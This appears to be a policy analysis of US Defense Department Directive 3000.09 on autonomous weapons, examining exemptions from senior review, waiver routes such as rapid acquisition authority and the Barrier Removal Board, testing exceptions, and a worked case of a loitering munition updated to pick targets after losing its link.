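The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, is by far the loosest. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, remarked that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without senior approval, so long as it did not target humans. Tanks usually have humans inside, and the directive does not specify whether a crewed tank counts as a materiel target.

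The 2023 text also allowed defensive weapons to be supervised remotely. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site. That could save lives when an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, but it could also kill people through a technical glitch. The exemption may not cover this case, because a remote operator with no link cannot supervise the weapon.

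#### Is its force both non-lethal and non-kinetic?

An autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, in line with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. A jammer that finds hostile drones and cuts their radio links by itself is a clear example. A launcher that throws nets at drones uses kinetic force, so it would need another exemption, perhaps the one for base defense. A device that picked people out of a crowd and dazzled them would need senior review because it targets people, even if it did no lasting harm.

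#### Does an earlier approval cover it?

An earlier approval can extend to later versions of a weapon, but the directive names five kinds of change that can end that cover.

| What has changed | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System algorithms | New targeting software replaces the software that officials examined |
| Intended missions | A weapon approved for coastal defense joins an offensive |
| Intended environments | A weapon approved for open desert gets a version for towns |
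| Intended targets | A weapon approved against tanks can now attack trucks |
| Expected countermeasures | Developers adapt the weapon for an enemy with much better decoys |

A substantially changed weapon needs a new review and both approvals again only if the change takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the wording of that approval matters. Teaching a munition to recognize one more model of tank is probably within scope if officials approved it for use against "armored vehicles", but probably not if they approved it against a single model.

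Frequent software updates make this test difficult to apply. In 2022, when the 2012 text was in force, CSIS asked whether a weapon would have to repeat the review every time developers retrained its machine-learning model on new examples to keep up with changing conditions. If so, an already demanding process could become impossible. CSIS proposed that senior officials approve the methods for producing and testing updates and specify which new features would require another review, much as regulators treat software in cars.

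The 2023 text has no separate rule for retraining, so officials have to judge whether a retrained model's algorithms "substantially differ". Retraining a model to recognize the same tanks more reliably looks like routine maintenance, unlike an update that teaches it to recognize trucks too.

The list of five changes applies to modified versions and variants. It does not clearly cover a commander taking an unmodified munition from the desert into a town, but paragraph 2.12.a still requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval.

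#### Is it an experiment?

A genuine experiment doesn't need approval for fielding, but it may still need approval for formal development if the project has gone past its preliminary design review.

The line between experimenting with a weapon and fielding it is somewhat harder to maintain now that the Pentagon uses experiments to get AI to its units. The January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War 2026) calls for "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands, feedback within days and updates that outpace the enemy. An office could describe a weapon's first months at the front in those terms, but using a weapon in combat counts as fielding even if the office is also collecting data.

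### Four worked cases

The table applies the questions to four weapons. A dash means that an earlier answer has already settled the matter.

| Question | Ship's close-in defense gun | Base's counter-drone gun | Loitering munition sent at a chosen target | Same munition, updated to pick armor after losing its link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous? | No, in automatic mode | No, in automatic mode | Yes | No |
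| Supervised defense against materiel? | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Non-lethal and non-kinetic? | – | – | – | No |
| Earlier approval? | – | – | – | No |
| Experiment? | – | – | – | No, if troops use it in combat |
| Result | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Senior review or waiver |

#### The ship's gun

The gun tracks incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, fires without waiting for a person, because the missile may be seconds away. That makes it autonomous, but it is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against a time-critical attack, shoots at missiles, and has an operator who can stop it.

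The exemption depends on that use. If the captain set the gun to fire automatically at crewed speedboats, the ship's lawyers would have to decide whether a boat with people aboard is a materiel target.

#### The base's gun

A gun that automatically shoots down drones over a staffed base meets the same conditions, even if its supervisor sits at another site. The policy in force in February 2021 expressly exempted this sort of defense, but some officers thought otherwise. That month, Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said policy did not let him take the human out of the loop, according to CSIS.

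The exempt gun still needs ordinary approvals, including a weapons safety review and permission to use radio frequencies. Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 is meant to speed these up. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the department's announcement, says approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. The memo does not change the policies on operational use and, as the announcement describes it, adds no exemption from senior review.

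Soldiers on foot are neither an installation nor a platform, so on a literal reading, a gun that fires automatically at drones attacking an infantry platoon in a field needs senior review. The same gun would not need review if it were protecting the platoon's robotic supply cart. It is hard to believe that the drafters wanted this result. A unit under drone attack might need a waiver, or it might avoid needing one by bringing a robot for the gun to protect.

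#### The munition with a chosen target

The original version of the loitering munition sends video to an operator, who picks a particular vehicle. The munition then steers itself to that vehicle. If the link fails on the final approach, it still strikes the vehicle the operator picked, so it remains semi-autonomous. If the link fails before the operator has picked a vehicle, it aborts its mission and crashes in an empty field.

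It would lose the exemption if it also had a mode like that of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that CSIS uses as an example of an autonomous weapon. In that mode, the Harpy circles for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and attacks the source without human approval.

#### The updated munition

Now suppose a war has begun and the enemy jams the link so well that most of the munitions crash before an operator can pick a target. The manufacturer writes an update that has the operator draw an area on a map before launch. If the munition loses its link, it searches that area and attacks an armored vehicle it recognizes.

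The operator still decides where to send the munition, when to launch it and what type of vehicle it may attack. But "armored vehicles" is a general class of target, not a specific target group under the directive, so the munition is autonomous in this mode. No one supervises it once the link is lost, and it seeks out vehicles to attack with a lethal warhead, so the exemptions for defense and for non-lethal force do not apply either.

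The modified munition also has no earlier approval. Senior officials never examined the original because it was exempt. Paragraph 1.2.c specifically requires review of autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. The Army wants to use the modified munition in battle, so it is not an experiment. It needs both senior approvals or a waiver of them.

An update that programmers finish in three weeks may never have a preliminary design review to mark the start of formal development, so it is unclear when the first approval is due. The directive does not address this. The Army could reasonably request both approvals together, and a waiver request should state whether it covers both.

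### Why an official in a hurry may prefer an exemption

Someone who needs the updated munition next month might try to show that it does not need a waiver after all.

The most plausible argument is that the operator has selected a specific target group. Suppose reconnaissance finds ten tanks in a wood, and the operator draws a tight box around the wood and launches at once. The munition will probably attack one of those ten. This case resembles the directive's example of a particular formation of tanks and its treatment of missiles that lock on after launch.

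The argument gets weaker as the box gets larger and the search gets longer. During an hour-long search of an area ten kilometers wide, the tanks may leave and an armored ambulance may drive in. If the software allowed only small boxes and short searches, the office could reasonably argue that the munition was semi-autonomous, and the munition would also be safer. An instruction in the manual to draw small boxes would support that argument much less, because the munition could still search larger areas.

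The exemption for defending drones requires an operator who can intervene, and the new mode is meant to work when no operator can. The munition therefore wouldn't qualify in that mode, even if another office sent it out alongside a surveillance drone and described attacks on nearby air-defense vehicles as "defending" the drone.

A program office may be tempted to claim an exemption on a weak argument, because an exemption is much easier to get than a waiver. The directive requires a document recording that a weapon is exempt, but nobody outside the program has to agree. One of four senior officials has to request a waiver, and the Deputy Secretary has to grant it. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon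 and the waiver's expected duration. The section does not require notice when an office decides that its weapon is exempt.

By granting a waiver, the Pentagon also concedes that the weapon selects its own targets. That could be embarrassing, because a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026, in a report carried by NDTV, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

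An exempt weapon still needs testing and legal review, but fewer outsiders might look at the results. According to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026), Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. GAO found that the office was watching only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track buying route.

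Officials also make the opposite mistake of thinking that the policy forbids weapons that senior officials could approve. CSIS cites General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, who said in April 2021 that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human. He took this to be current policy. An officer who believes that the policy forbids a weapon may never ask for it, even if troops need it and senior officials would have approved it.

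A service that is unsure whether its weapon needs review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. It should describe the mode most likely to require review, which for the updated munition is how it operates after the link fails. Otherwise the group may base its advice on an incomplete description of the weapon.

### Whether a wider power could set the review aside

#### The Secretary's own authority

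The waiver clause names only the Deputy Secretary, but it does not limit the Secretary, who has legal authority over the whole department. Within the law, the Secretary could cancel or rewrite the senior review requirement, or exempt a single weapon from it.

What Congress is told may depend on the form of the order. A change to the directive triggers one notice requirement, and a waiver under the directive triggers another, in section 1061. A one-off order from the Secretary that excuses a weapon from the review has the same effect as a waiver, and section 1061 covers "any waiver" under the directive without specifying who has to grant it. A lawyer could still argue that such an order is neither a change nor a waiver, but that would be a poor reason not to notify Congress.

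#### The Barrier Removal Board

The Department of War AI strategy that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 instructs the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The senior review is one such requirement, but the strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, which requires the review, so it is unclear whether the board could waive it.

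Taken literally, the board's power is wide enough to cover the senior review. The strategy calls for eliminating obstacles to data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Someone waiting for the senior review could fairly see it as one of those policies. The order also comes from the Secretary, who can override a directive that a Deputy Secretary issued.

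Still, the better reading is that the board cannot waive the review. The directive has a waiver clause, and lawyers generally presume that a broad instruction does not displace a specific rule it never mentions. Under that clause, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can request a waiver, but only the Deputy Secretary can grant it. If the under secretary's own board could also grant one, the Deputy Secretary's approval would not be necessary.

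Hegseth's description of the arrangement gives this reading some support. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said it could waive non-statutory requirements and escalate to the Deputy Secretary matters that slow AI down. A request to skip the senior review seems like a natural thing to escalate. This evidence isn't conclusive, but the department could settle the question with one sentence in the updated directive. Until it does, a program office that relied on the board alone would be taking a risk, because a commander's lawyer could refuse to accept the board's decision in place of the senior approvals.

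The board may have a stronger claim to authority over the duties that a waiver of senior review leaves in force, such as testing. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the obstacles to eliminate, and the directive's testing rules are mostly internal policy. For the updated munition, the Deputy Secretary could waive the senior approvals and the board could then waive some of the trials. Neither document requires anyone to consider the combined effect of the two waivers. The board could not waive testing that Congress requires.

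The Senate committee's draft defense bill would restrict the board further. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the existing review process into statute, so the review would no longer be a non-statutory requirement. It would also require that autonomous weapons let human operators supervise them and include ways to intervene in or end an attack. The updated munition would have trouble meeting that standard, since it searches for targets after the link is lost.

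### The new drone organizations and the review

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo creating a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, whose office now oversees nearly all of the Pentagon's drone programs. Major defense acquisition programs stay with the services. Military Times reports that the office answers to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, decides whether its programs advance through development, and can stop any system from reaching the field.

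The updated munition would probably come under this office. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* lists "autonomy, artificial intelligence, and swarming software" as a separate item in the office's portfolio, so the office could have authority over the update even if the department classed the munition as a missile.

Published accounts of the memo give the office no role in the senior review. Its head is neither a reviewer nor one of the four officials who can request a waiver. According to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*, the memo says the office "will take precedence on all acquisition matters" in running drone programs, after only the Secretary and the Deputy. The office's permission to proceed does not replace the senior approvals, because the directive describes them as additional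 to the requirements of other policies. This weighs against reading the memo as letting the office overrule the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment on fielding.

The office will still affect the review in practice. It has a large say in when a program enters formal development, and so in when the first approval is due. It also reports to Feinberg, which is uncomfortable because he would decide whether to waive the review for weapons the office has orders to field quickly.

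The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has no role in the review either, at least in the plans made public so far. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the President can establish the command under existing law, while Vincent reports that a new command of this kind must be authorized by statute. Either way, under the 2023 text, the command could not use the updated munition without senior approval or a waiver.

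National Law Review notes that the Senate committee's bill proposes a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests. After a waiver, the command that wanted the munition could also decide whether it had passed its tests.

On October 1, 2026, acting Army secretary Adam Telle issued guidance calling for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. Despite the label, these weapons may not meet the directive's definition of autonomous, so program offices will have to decide for each one while working toward that deadline.

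## Judging urgency by the tests that other emergency exceptions use

A program office seeking a waiver has to convince the Deputy Secretary that the military need is urgent. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 doesn't define urgency, but several other US rules let officials skip normal steps in an emergency, and most describe the emergency more specifically. These rules don't bind the Deputy Secretary's waiver decisions, but they show what Congress and the Pentagon have accepted as urgent elsewhere. A request that meets one of their tests is therefore easier to defend than a claim of urgency alone.

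A convincing request has to show that troops need the weapon soon and that the senior review would keep them from getting it in time. Suppose a factory needs ten weeks to build the munitions and the review takes six. Officials can do the review while the factory works, so a waiver would save no time.

### Urgent operational needs

When a commander in the field asks for equipment that can't wait for the normal buying process, the Pentagon has someone else confirm the need. A combatant commander can submit a joint urgent operational need for an operation already under way, or a joint emergent operational need for one the commander expects. The Joint Staff validates both kinds, and each service validates its own urgent needs.

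DoD Instruction 5000.81, in effect since the end of 2019, sets the rules for buying urgently needed equipment. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints it word for word and adds the department's own rules. In the Air Force, the general staff's requirements office validates the need, and a different official, the acquisition chief, approves how the program will run. The waiver clause has no separate validation step, since any of four officials can assert the need and the Deputy Secretary can accept their assertion.

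#### The 2025 reforms

DoDI 5000.81, the buying instruction, still appears to be in force, but the status of the rules that define an urgent need is less clear. The instruction relies on the joint requirements system for its definitions and for the Joint Staff's validation procedure. In 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered officials to rescind that system's instructions and manuals within 120 days. The memo also provided for the transition of "essential Joint Staff acceleration activities", so the Joint Staff may still validate urgent requests under a newer procedure.

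Official guidance was still partly out of date in July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a reference page from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, still listed DoDI 5000.81 as a governing policy and also listed the old joint requirements manual. Someone who cites a validated need in a waiver request should attach the validation and name the procedure that produced it.

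#### A different phrase in the waiver clause

The Department of Defense's *Rapid Fulfillment of Combatant Commander Urgent Operational Needs* (2022) sets the wider policy on urgent requests from the field. Its title adds "other quick action requirements" to the "urgent operational needs" in the title of the 2012 version. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2022 version in October, three months before she approved the reissue of Directive 3000.09.

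The department therefore had an established term for urgent requests when it rewrote the waiver clause, but used "urgent military need" instead. The most natural reading is that a validated operational need is good evidence for a waiver, but the Deputy Secretary can grant a waiver without one. They can also refuse a waiver for a weapon with a validated need, perhaps because another weapon would do.

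### The two-year route under DoDI 5000.81

Before development starts on this route, an official called the milestone decision authority, who decides whether a program can advance, checks four conditions:

- The equipment can reach troops within two years.
- It doesn't require substantial development.
- It uses proven and available technology.
- The department can buy it under a fixed-price contract.

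The same official can make exceptions to all four. The instruction's rule on necessity is stricter. It makes the urgent route inappropriate if normal budgeting could deliver the equipment in an acceptable time. There are also cost limits of $525 million for development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A software update for a munition would be unlikely to reach either limit.

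The program manager has to compare solutions, including existing equipment from the US or abroad, and consider any suggested ones that need no new equipment, such as different tactics. The comparison includes the risk to the commander if nothing effective arrives by the commander's deadline. The decision authority can therefore test the plan against a deadline, which the waiver clause doesn't require anyone to set.

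#### What a program can skip

Programs on this route can skip much of the usual paperwork and many reviews. They generally don't need a full master plan for testing, and the decision authority can accept known defects, even safety defects, after consulting the users. The Department of the Air Force adds that the program should involve its military lawyers, along with the other support offices that need to know how urgent the work is.

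But someone still has to assess the equipment's performance and safety. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation monitors all urgent programs but selects only some for oversight. For those programs, the Director approves the test plans and must concur that the equipment performs satisfactorily and is ready to deploy. A waiver of the senior review would leave that outside check in place.

A validated need doesn't remove the senior review either, because Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of the acquisition route. The instruction lets the decision authority approve "any appropriate waivers to statute or regulation", but that wording probably doesn't cover a review that only the Deputy Secretary can waive under Directive 3000.09.

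#### What happens to the equipment afterwards

Within a year of the equipment entering service, the organization responsible for it must appoint an official to analyze its future. The analysis covers performance, accidents and long-term need. The official then recommends one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Termination | The military disarms or disposes of the equipment |
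| Sustainment for the current contingency | Troops keep using it, and officials renew and document the decision at least every two years |
| Transition to a program of record | It becomes part of the permanent inventory, with regular funding |

The head of the organization has four months to record a decision. The Air Force also requires continuous monitoring and evaluation while the equipment is in service. If the Pentagon bought a waived weapon through this route, the analysis would give officials a natural date to reconsider the waiver, which otherwise has no expiration date. The instruction doesn't require officials to discuss the waiver, so the waiver memo should require it.

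### Rapid acquisition authority

The Pentagon has a stronger statutory power called rapid acquisition authority. Congress enacted it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003 and rewrote it as section 3601 of Title 10 in December 2022. A May 2026 copy of Counsel Stack's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities* lists no amendment after December 2024. DoDI 5000.81 still cites the 2003 act, but a request should cite section 3601.

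Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide that the need is urgent, and must do so in writing. Two of the three grounds could apply to a physical weapon:

- **Casualties:** A documented deficiency has led to combat casualties or is likely to.
- **Operations:** A documented deficiency affects an ongoing or anticipated contingency operation and could lead to loss of life or critical mission failure.

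The remaining ground covers cyber capabilities that the military needs because of a cyberattack. All three grounds require a specific gap in what US forces can do. The other two also require documentation of that gap, so a general statement that autonomous weapons matter in modern war wouldn't be enough.

After the decision, a designated senior official tries to get a contract signed within 15 days. That official can waive laws and regulations on requirements, testing, production, fielding and contracting, but only after determining in writing that each one "would unnecessarily impede" the urgent work. "Unnecessarily" means the official has to consider whether the delay a rule causes is avoidable. If the equipment can't arrive without extensive delay, the official must have an interim solution deployed.

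The official can't waive section 3601 itself, laws that impose civil or criminal penalties, or laws on the proper spending of appropriated funds. Spending under each of the three grounds is capped at $200 million a year. The official can use this authority to pay for keeping equipment in service for no more than two years, but the waivers have no stated end date.

If the need is based on casualties, the Secretary notifies the congressional defense committees within 15 days after the decision. If it is based on operations, the committees must receive the notice at least 10 days before the decision takes effect. Both notices identify the capability, its expected cost and the source of the money, but they don't have to list the rules that the official waived.

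#### Looser and stricter versions

Congress has also written variants of this power for particular parts of the military. Under a 2023 law, the secretary of a military department can start urgent development to exploit a new technology or respond to an emerging threat, even if no operation is under way. The Secretary of Defense must approve, and the service secretary must explain why waiting for the next presidential budget would harm national defense. The development can last up to a year and can be extended once, for another year, to move the work to a regular program.

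Special Operations Command has a variant with a tighter rule on defects. Before anyone deploys an item that falls short of its original requirements, the commander must determine that the defect is acceptable for national security reasons. The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of each use of the procedure, according to Counsel Stack. Urgent grounds include avoiding collateral damage when the mission depends on it. An office could argue similarly for an autonomous weapon that hit the right target more reliably than the one it replaced, but it would need test results to prove that.

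#### Whether this authority could waive the senior review

Officials could probably use rapid acquisition authority to waive the senior review, even though the statute in the U.S. Code doesn't mention autonomous weapons. The statute allows waivers of regulations on development and fielding, and the senior review comes before both. DoDI 5000.81 describes the authority as covering a "law, policy, directive, or regulation", which seems to include Directive 3000.09.

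On that reading, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would find the munition urgently needed, and the designated official would then decide whether the review impeded it. The Deputy Secretary might never consider the review itself. Under the 2023 law, a service secretary could make a similar argument for waiving the review. The designated official could also waive testing duties that the directive's waiver clause leaves in force.

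Directive 3000.09 imposes its approvals at exactly the stages that the statute covers. A lawyer could still argue that the directive sets policy on the use of force and that Congress meant only to speed up purchasing, but the overlap makes that argument seem weak. The statutory route also has stricter tests than the waiver clause, and a spending cap. Its main weakness is that an office could send Congress the required notice about the munition without mentioning that the senior review had been skipped. A careful office would also send the notice that section 1061 requires for waivers.

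### Exceptions to testing

#### Live-fire tests

Live-fire testing examines how well a weapon damages its targets and how well a crewed system survives enemy fire. Section 4172 of Title 10 (formerly section 2366) requires realistic tests for major systems and large munitions programs before full production.

To grant the law's ordinary waiver, the Secretary must certify to Congress, normally before Milestone B, that the tests would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explain how the department will evaluate the system instead. The President can also suspend the law's requirements in time of war or mobilization. Short of war or mobilization, someone who needs an urgent exception would look to rapid acquisition authority, which covers laws on testing.

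Under DoDI 5000.81, urgent programs must still do live-fire testing where it applies. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the live-fire plans for programs under that office's oversight, and the services approve the rest. Plans that need the Director's approval are due 60 days before the tests start, a long wait for an update that programmers can write in three weeks.

The senior reviewers would learn little from these tests about how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets. A warhead can destroy a tank in a test even if the weapon's software would mistake a tractor for a tank.

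#### Fielding before operational testing is complete

Operational testing examines whether ordinary troops can use a weapon effectively under realistic conditions. Section 3601 lets the Pentagon deploy urgently needed equipment before this testing is complete, but the equipment still needs a shorter operational assessment under procedures the Director sets. The official deciding on deployment must also be told of any way the equipment falls short of the original urgent request.

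The official making that decision may reject a weapon because of a defect, but the procedures can't require the official to do so. This is a sensible compromise for equipment such as a vehicle with a weak air conditioner, but it's more troubling for an autonomous weapon that sometimes attacks ambulances, even though the law of war would still restrict the weapon's use.

The Director keeps the right to access operational records and data to finish the testing. The Secretary decides when and how to provide them, consistent with operational security. According to the U.S. Code, this right applies to early deployment under section 3601 "or under any other authority", so it should cover a weapon that reaches troops after a waiver of the senior review. Anyone drafting the waiver could cite this right and set dates for sending the data.

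### Waivers in civilian AI policy

Civilian agencies also have waivers for AI rules. The main one is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions on civil rights, government services or safety.

Under the memo, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a specific use if a written, system-specific risk assessment shows that applying it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers centrally, reassess them when conditions change significantly and report them to the budget office. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, so the Pentagon can't use this waiver for autonomous weapons. Its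 test is still a useful analogy because it allows a waiver when the safeguard itself would make things worse.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in 2026. According to MeriTalk, the department's revised Directive 139-08 lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on certain uses of AI. One ban stops officials from relying solely on AI output to make arrests or deny government benefits. To grant a waiver, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances, and document the technical and operational reasons. The waiver can't override law, regulation or governmentwide policy.

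MeriTalk's account doesn't mention an urgency requirement. An officer could apparently set aside a prohibition for an ordinary operational reason, as long as the file included an explanation. The Pentagon's waiver clause requires urgency but doesn't require an explanation in the file.

The limit on overriding governmentwide policy may also restrict less than it seems to. Homeland Security's directive applies to AI in national security systems, but M-25-21 excludes those systems, so the limit would have to come from some other rule.

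### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 28, 2026 requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to Vincent, the corrected copy, dated November 5, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates counter-drone work.

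To support this, the memo gives each approval step a responsible official, a deadline and a route for escalation, ExecutiveGov reports. If another service or agency has already cleared a component, a use or a test result, officials must use that work to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. Reusing earlier work could save weeks without lowering the standard of evidence, if the earlier test used similar conditions.

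The Deputy Secretary could limit a waiver of the senior review to 90 days and one region, and set a date for the full review. Such a waiver would resemble the memo's interim approvals, which depend on early test results.

The main change in the corrected copy is that components now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of through a deputy general counsel for the new drone office. Hegseth also deleted a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy. A footnote describes the correction as removing references to the deputy, so the ten-day target for legal reviews presumably still stands.

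The memo is useful to someone judging a waiver mainly because it records the consequences of delay. A requester could do the same for any weapon, as long as the record also covered the harm the weapon might cause.

### The exceptions side by side

The table compares the exceptions with the waiver clause. "Test director" means the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | What officials may skip | What they may not skip | Time limit | Report owed |
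| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver clause, 2023 text | "Urgent military need", undefined | Deputy Secretary | Both senior approvals and their checklists | Other duties in the directive, including testing and legal review | None | None in the directive; section 1061 requires notice to Congress within 30 days |
| Urgent needs under DoDI 5000.81 | Validated need that normal budgeting can't meet in time | Joint Staff or service validates; milestone decision authority approves the program | Much paperwork; repair of some known defects | Performance and safety assessment; test director's concurrence if under oversight | Fielding within two years, with exceptions; analysis of its future starts within a year of service | Decision on the equipment's future; joint needs also go to the Joint Staff |
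| Rapid acquisition authority | Documented gap that causes or threatens casualties or mission failure; separate cyber ground | Secretary or Deputy finds the need; designated official waives rules | Rules on requirements, testing, fielding and contracting | Section 3601; penalty laws; spending laws | None on waivers; two years for sustainment money | Notice to Congress, 15 days after or 10 days before, depending on the ground |
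| Live-fire waiver | Tests unreasonably expensive and impractical | Secretary | Required live-fire tests | Another form of evaluation | Normally granted before Milestone B | Certification and report to Congress |
| Fielding before operational testing ends, under section 3601 | Urgent need | Official responsible for deployment | Completion of testing before use | Operational assessment; disclosure of defects | None stated | Data to the test director |
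| M-25-21 | Safeguard would raise overall risk or block critical operations | Agency's chief AI officer | Minimum safeguards for high-impact AI | Written risk assessment | None fixed; reassessment after significant changes | Report to the budget office |
| Homeland Security Directive 139-08 | Technical and operational reasons; no urgency test reported | Department's chief AI officer | Any requirement, including prohibitions | Law, regulation and governmentwide policy | None reported | Internal documentation |
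| Counter-drone memo, interim approval | Tests point to low or manageable risk | Official responsible for the approval | Waiting for longer documentation | Lawful and safe use | Official can set one; ten-day target for legal reviews | Delays and denials go to the task force |

### Evidence for the updated munition

Suppose the Army is already at war and requests a waiver of senior review for the updated loitering munition, which picks its own targets once jamming cuts its link. Each of the other emergency exceptions would require different evidence that the need is urgent.

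#### A validated request

The urgent-needs process would start when the theater commander submits a request specifying what the troops lack and when they need it. The best supporting evidence would be a count of launches and of the munitions that lost their link before the operator picked a target. The Army would also need a testable standard for the update, such as the share of tanks it must find under jamming.

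Comparing alternatives could weaken the Army's case for a waiver. A harder-to-jam radio might fix the problem. The directive also doesn't cover munitions that an operator steers through a fiber-optic cable, and one of those might be available in a month. The Army would still urgently need to stop tanks, but it might not urgently need an autonomous weapon to do it.

The update easily meets the two-year limit. It may fail the condition on proven technology, because the airframe and warhead have worked in combat but the software that chooses targets hasn't. The decision authority could make an exception, but should have to explain why the unproven part is safe enough to use.

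#### A documented deficiency

Under rapid acquisition authority, the Army could argue that the jamming causes casualties, because tanks that survive go on to kill soldiers. It would need to connect specific failures to specific casualties, or show that such casualties were likely. For example, after-action reports might show that a unit launched eight munitions at an advancing column, lost seven to jamming and was then overrun.

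The operational ground would be easier to prove, since the Army would only have to show that the failures affected the campaign and could lead to deaths or the failure of a critical mission. However, Congress would have to receive notice ten days before the decision took effect. An office that couldn't wait that long would need the stronger evidence of casualties.

The designated official would also have to explain how the senior review unnecessarily impeded the munition. For this, the Army should supply the production and shipping schedule, the date training ends, and the reviewers' estimate of how long they need. If the reviewers promised an answer in five days, it would be hard to call the review an unnecessary obstacle.

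#### Test results

None of this evidence would matter for the ordinary live-fire waiver. The number of soldiers dying doesn't affect whether a warhead test is too expensive, and the older tests may still be valid if the update leaves the warhead unchanged.

For an operational assessment, the Army would have to test the new software against jamming, decoys and civilian vehicles, then tell the deployment official about the software's mistakes. An interim approval modeled on the counter-drone memo would require results indicating low or manageable risk. If nobody had tested the software near civilian traffic, the Army would not meet that requirement, even if it proved that the need was desperate. The software might still qualify for use in empty desert, where the existing results were good enough.

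#### Comparing the risks

Homeland Security's approach would require the least from the Army. A memo would give both a technical and an operational reason if it explained that jamming breaks the link and that the software lets the munition keep working without it. Under M-25-21's test, the Army would have to show that keeping the senior review would raise the overall risk or block a critical operation.

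The Army might make that comparison as follows, using invented figures and counting every life equally. Suppose two people die each week for lack of the munition and the review would delay it by six weeks, so the delay would lead to 12 deaths. Suppose also that the review has a 20 percent chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise kill 40 people. The review would then save eight lives on average, so waiving it would save four more lives than conducting it.

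Now suppose the munitions can't ship for five weeks anyway. The review would then add only one week of delay, which would lead to two deaths, and it would still prevent eight on average. The troops need the munitions as urgently as before, but a waiver is no longer justified.

Real estimates would be far less certain, particularly any estimate of the chance of a hidden fault in software that nobody has tested properly. A "risk of inaction" entry would record the lives lost to delay but could leave out the deaths that the review might prevent. The Deputy Secretary should ask for estimates of both, and for the evidence behind them.

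#### The same munition in peacetime

Suppose instead that there is no war and the Army wants the update because a rival is building better jammers. The waiver clause might still apply, but the other tests would be harder to meet. A combatant commander could claim an emergent need only by pointing to an operation the command expects. Rapid acquisition authority would require a documented deficiency that was likely to cause casualties or that affected an anticipated contingency. The test in the 2023 law for the military departments would be the easiest of these to meet because it covers emerging threats, but the Army secretary would have to explain why the work couldn't wait for the next budget.

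A request to skip the approval before formal development is hard to justify for a weapon that needs years of engineering, because reviewers can usually examine the plans in a small fraction of that time. But for the three-week update, the same approval could easily take longer than the programming.

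## What happened when wartime urgency shortened testing

The Pentagon does not appear to have disclosed any waiver of the senior review under either version of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't check how a waived weapon performed. The available evidence is indirect. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military rushed equipment to troops before it had finished testing it, and auditors later examined the results. Most of this equipment was vehicles, detectors and cameras, which don't select targets. The Patriot air defense system is closer to an autonomous weapon, but nobody waived a review to field it.

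### Mine-resistant vehicles

In mid-2008, homemade bombs caused about 75 percent of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The Pentagon responded mainly with the mine-resistant ambush protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy armored truck for carrying troops. The dates and production totals below come from *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2009), a GAO director's testimony to Congress.

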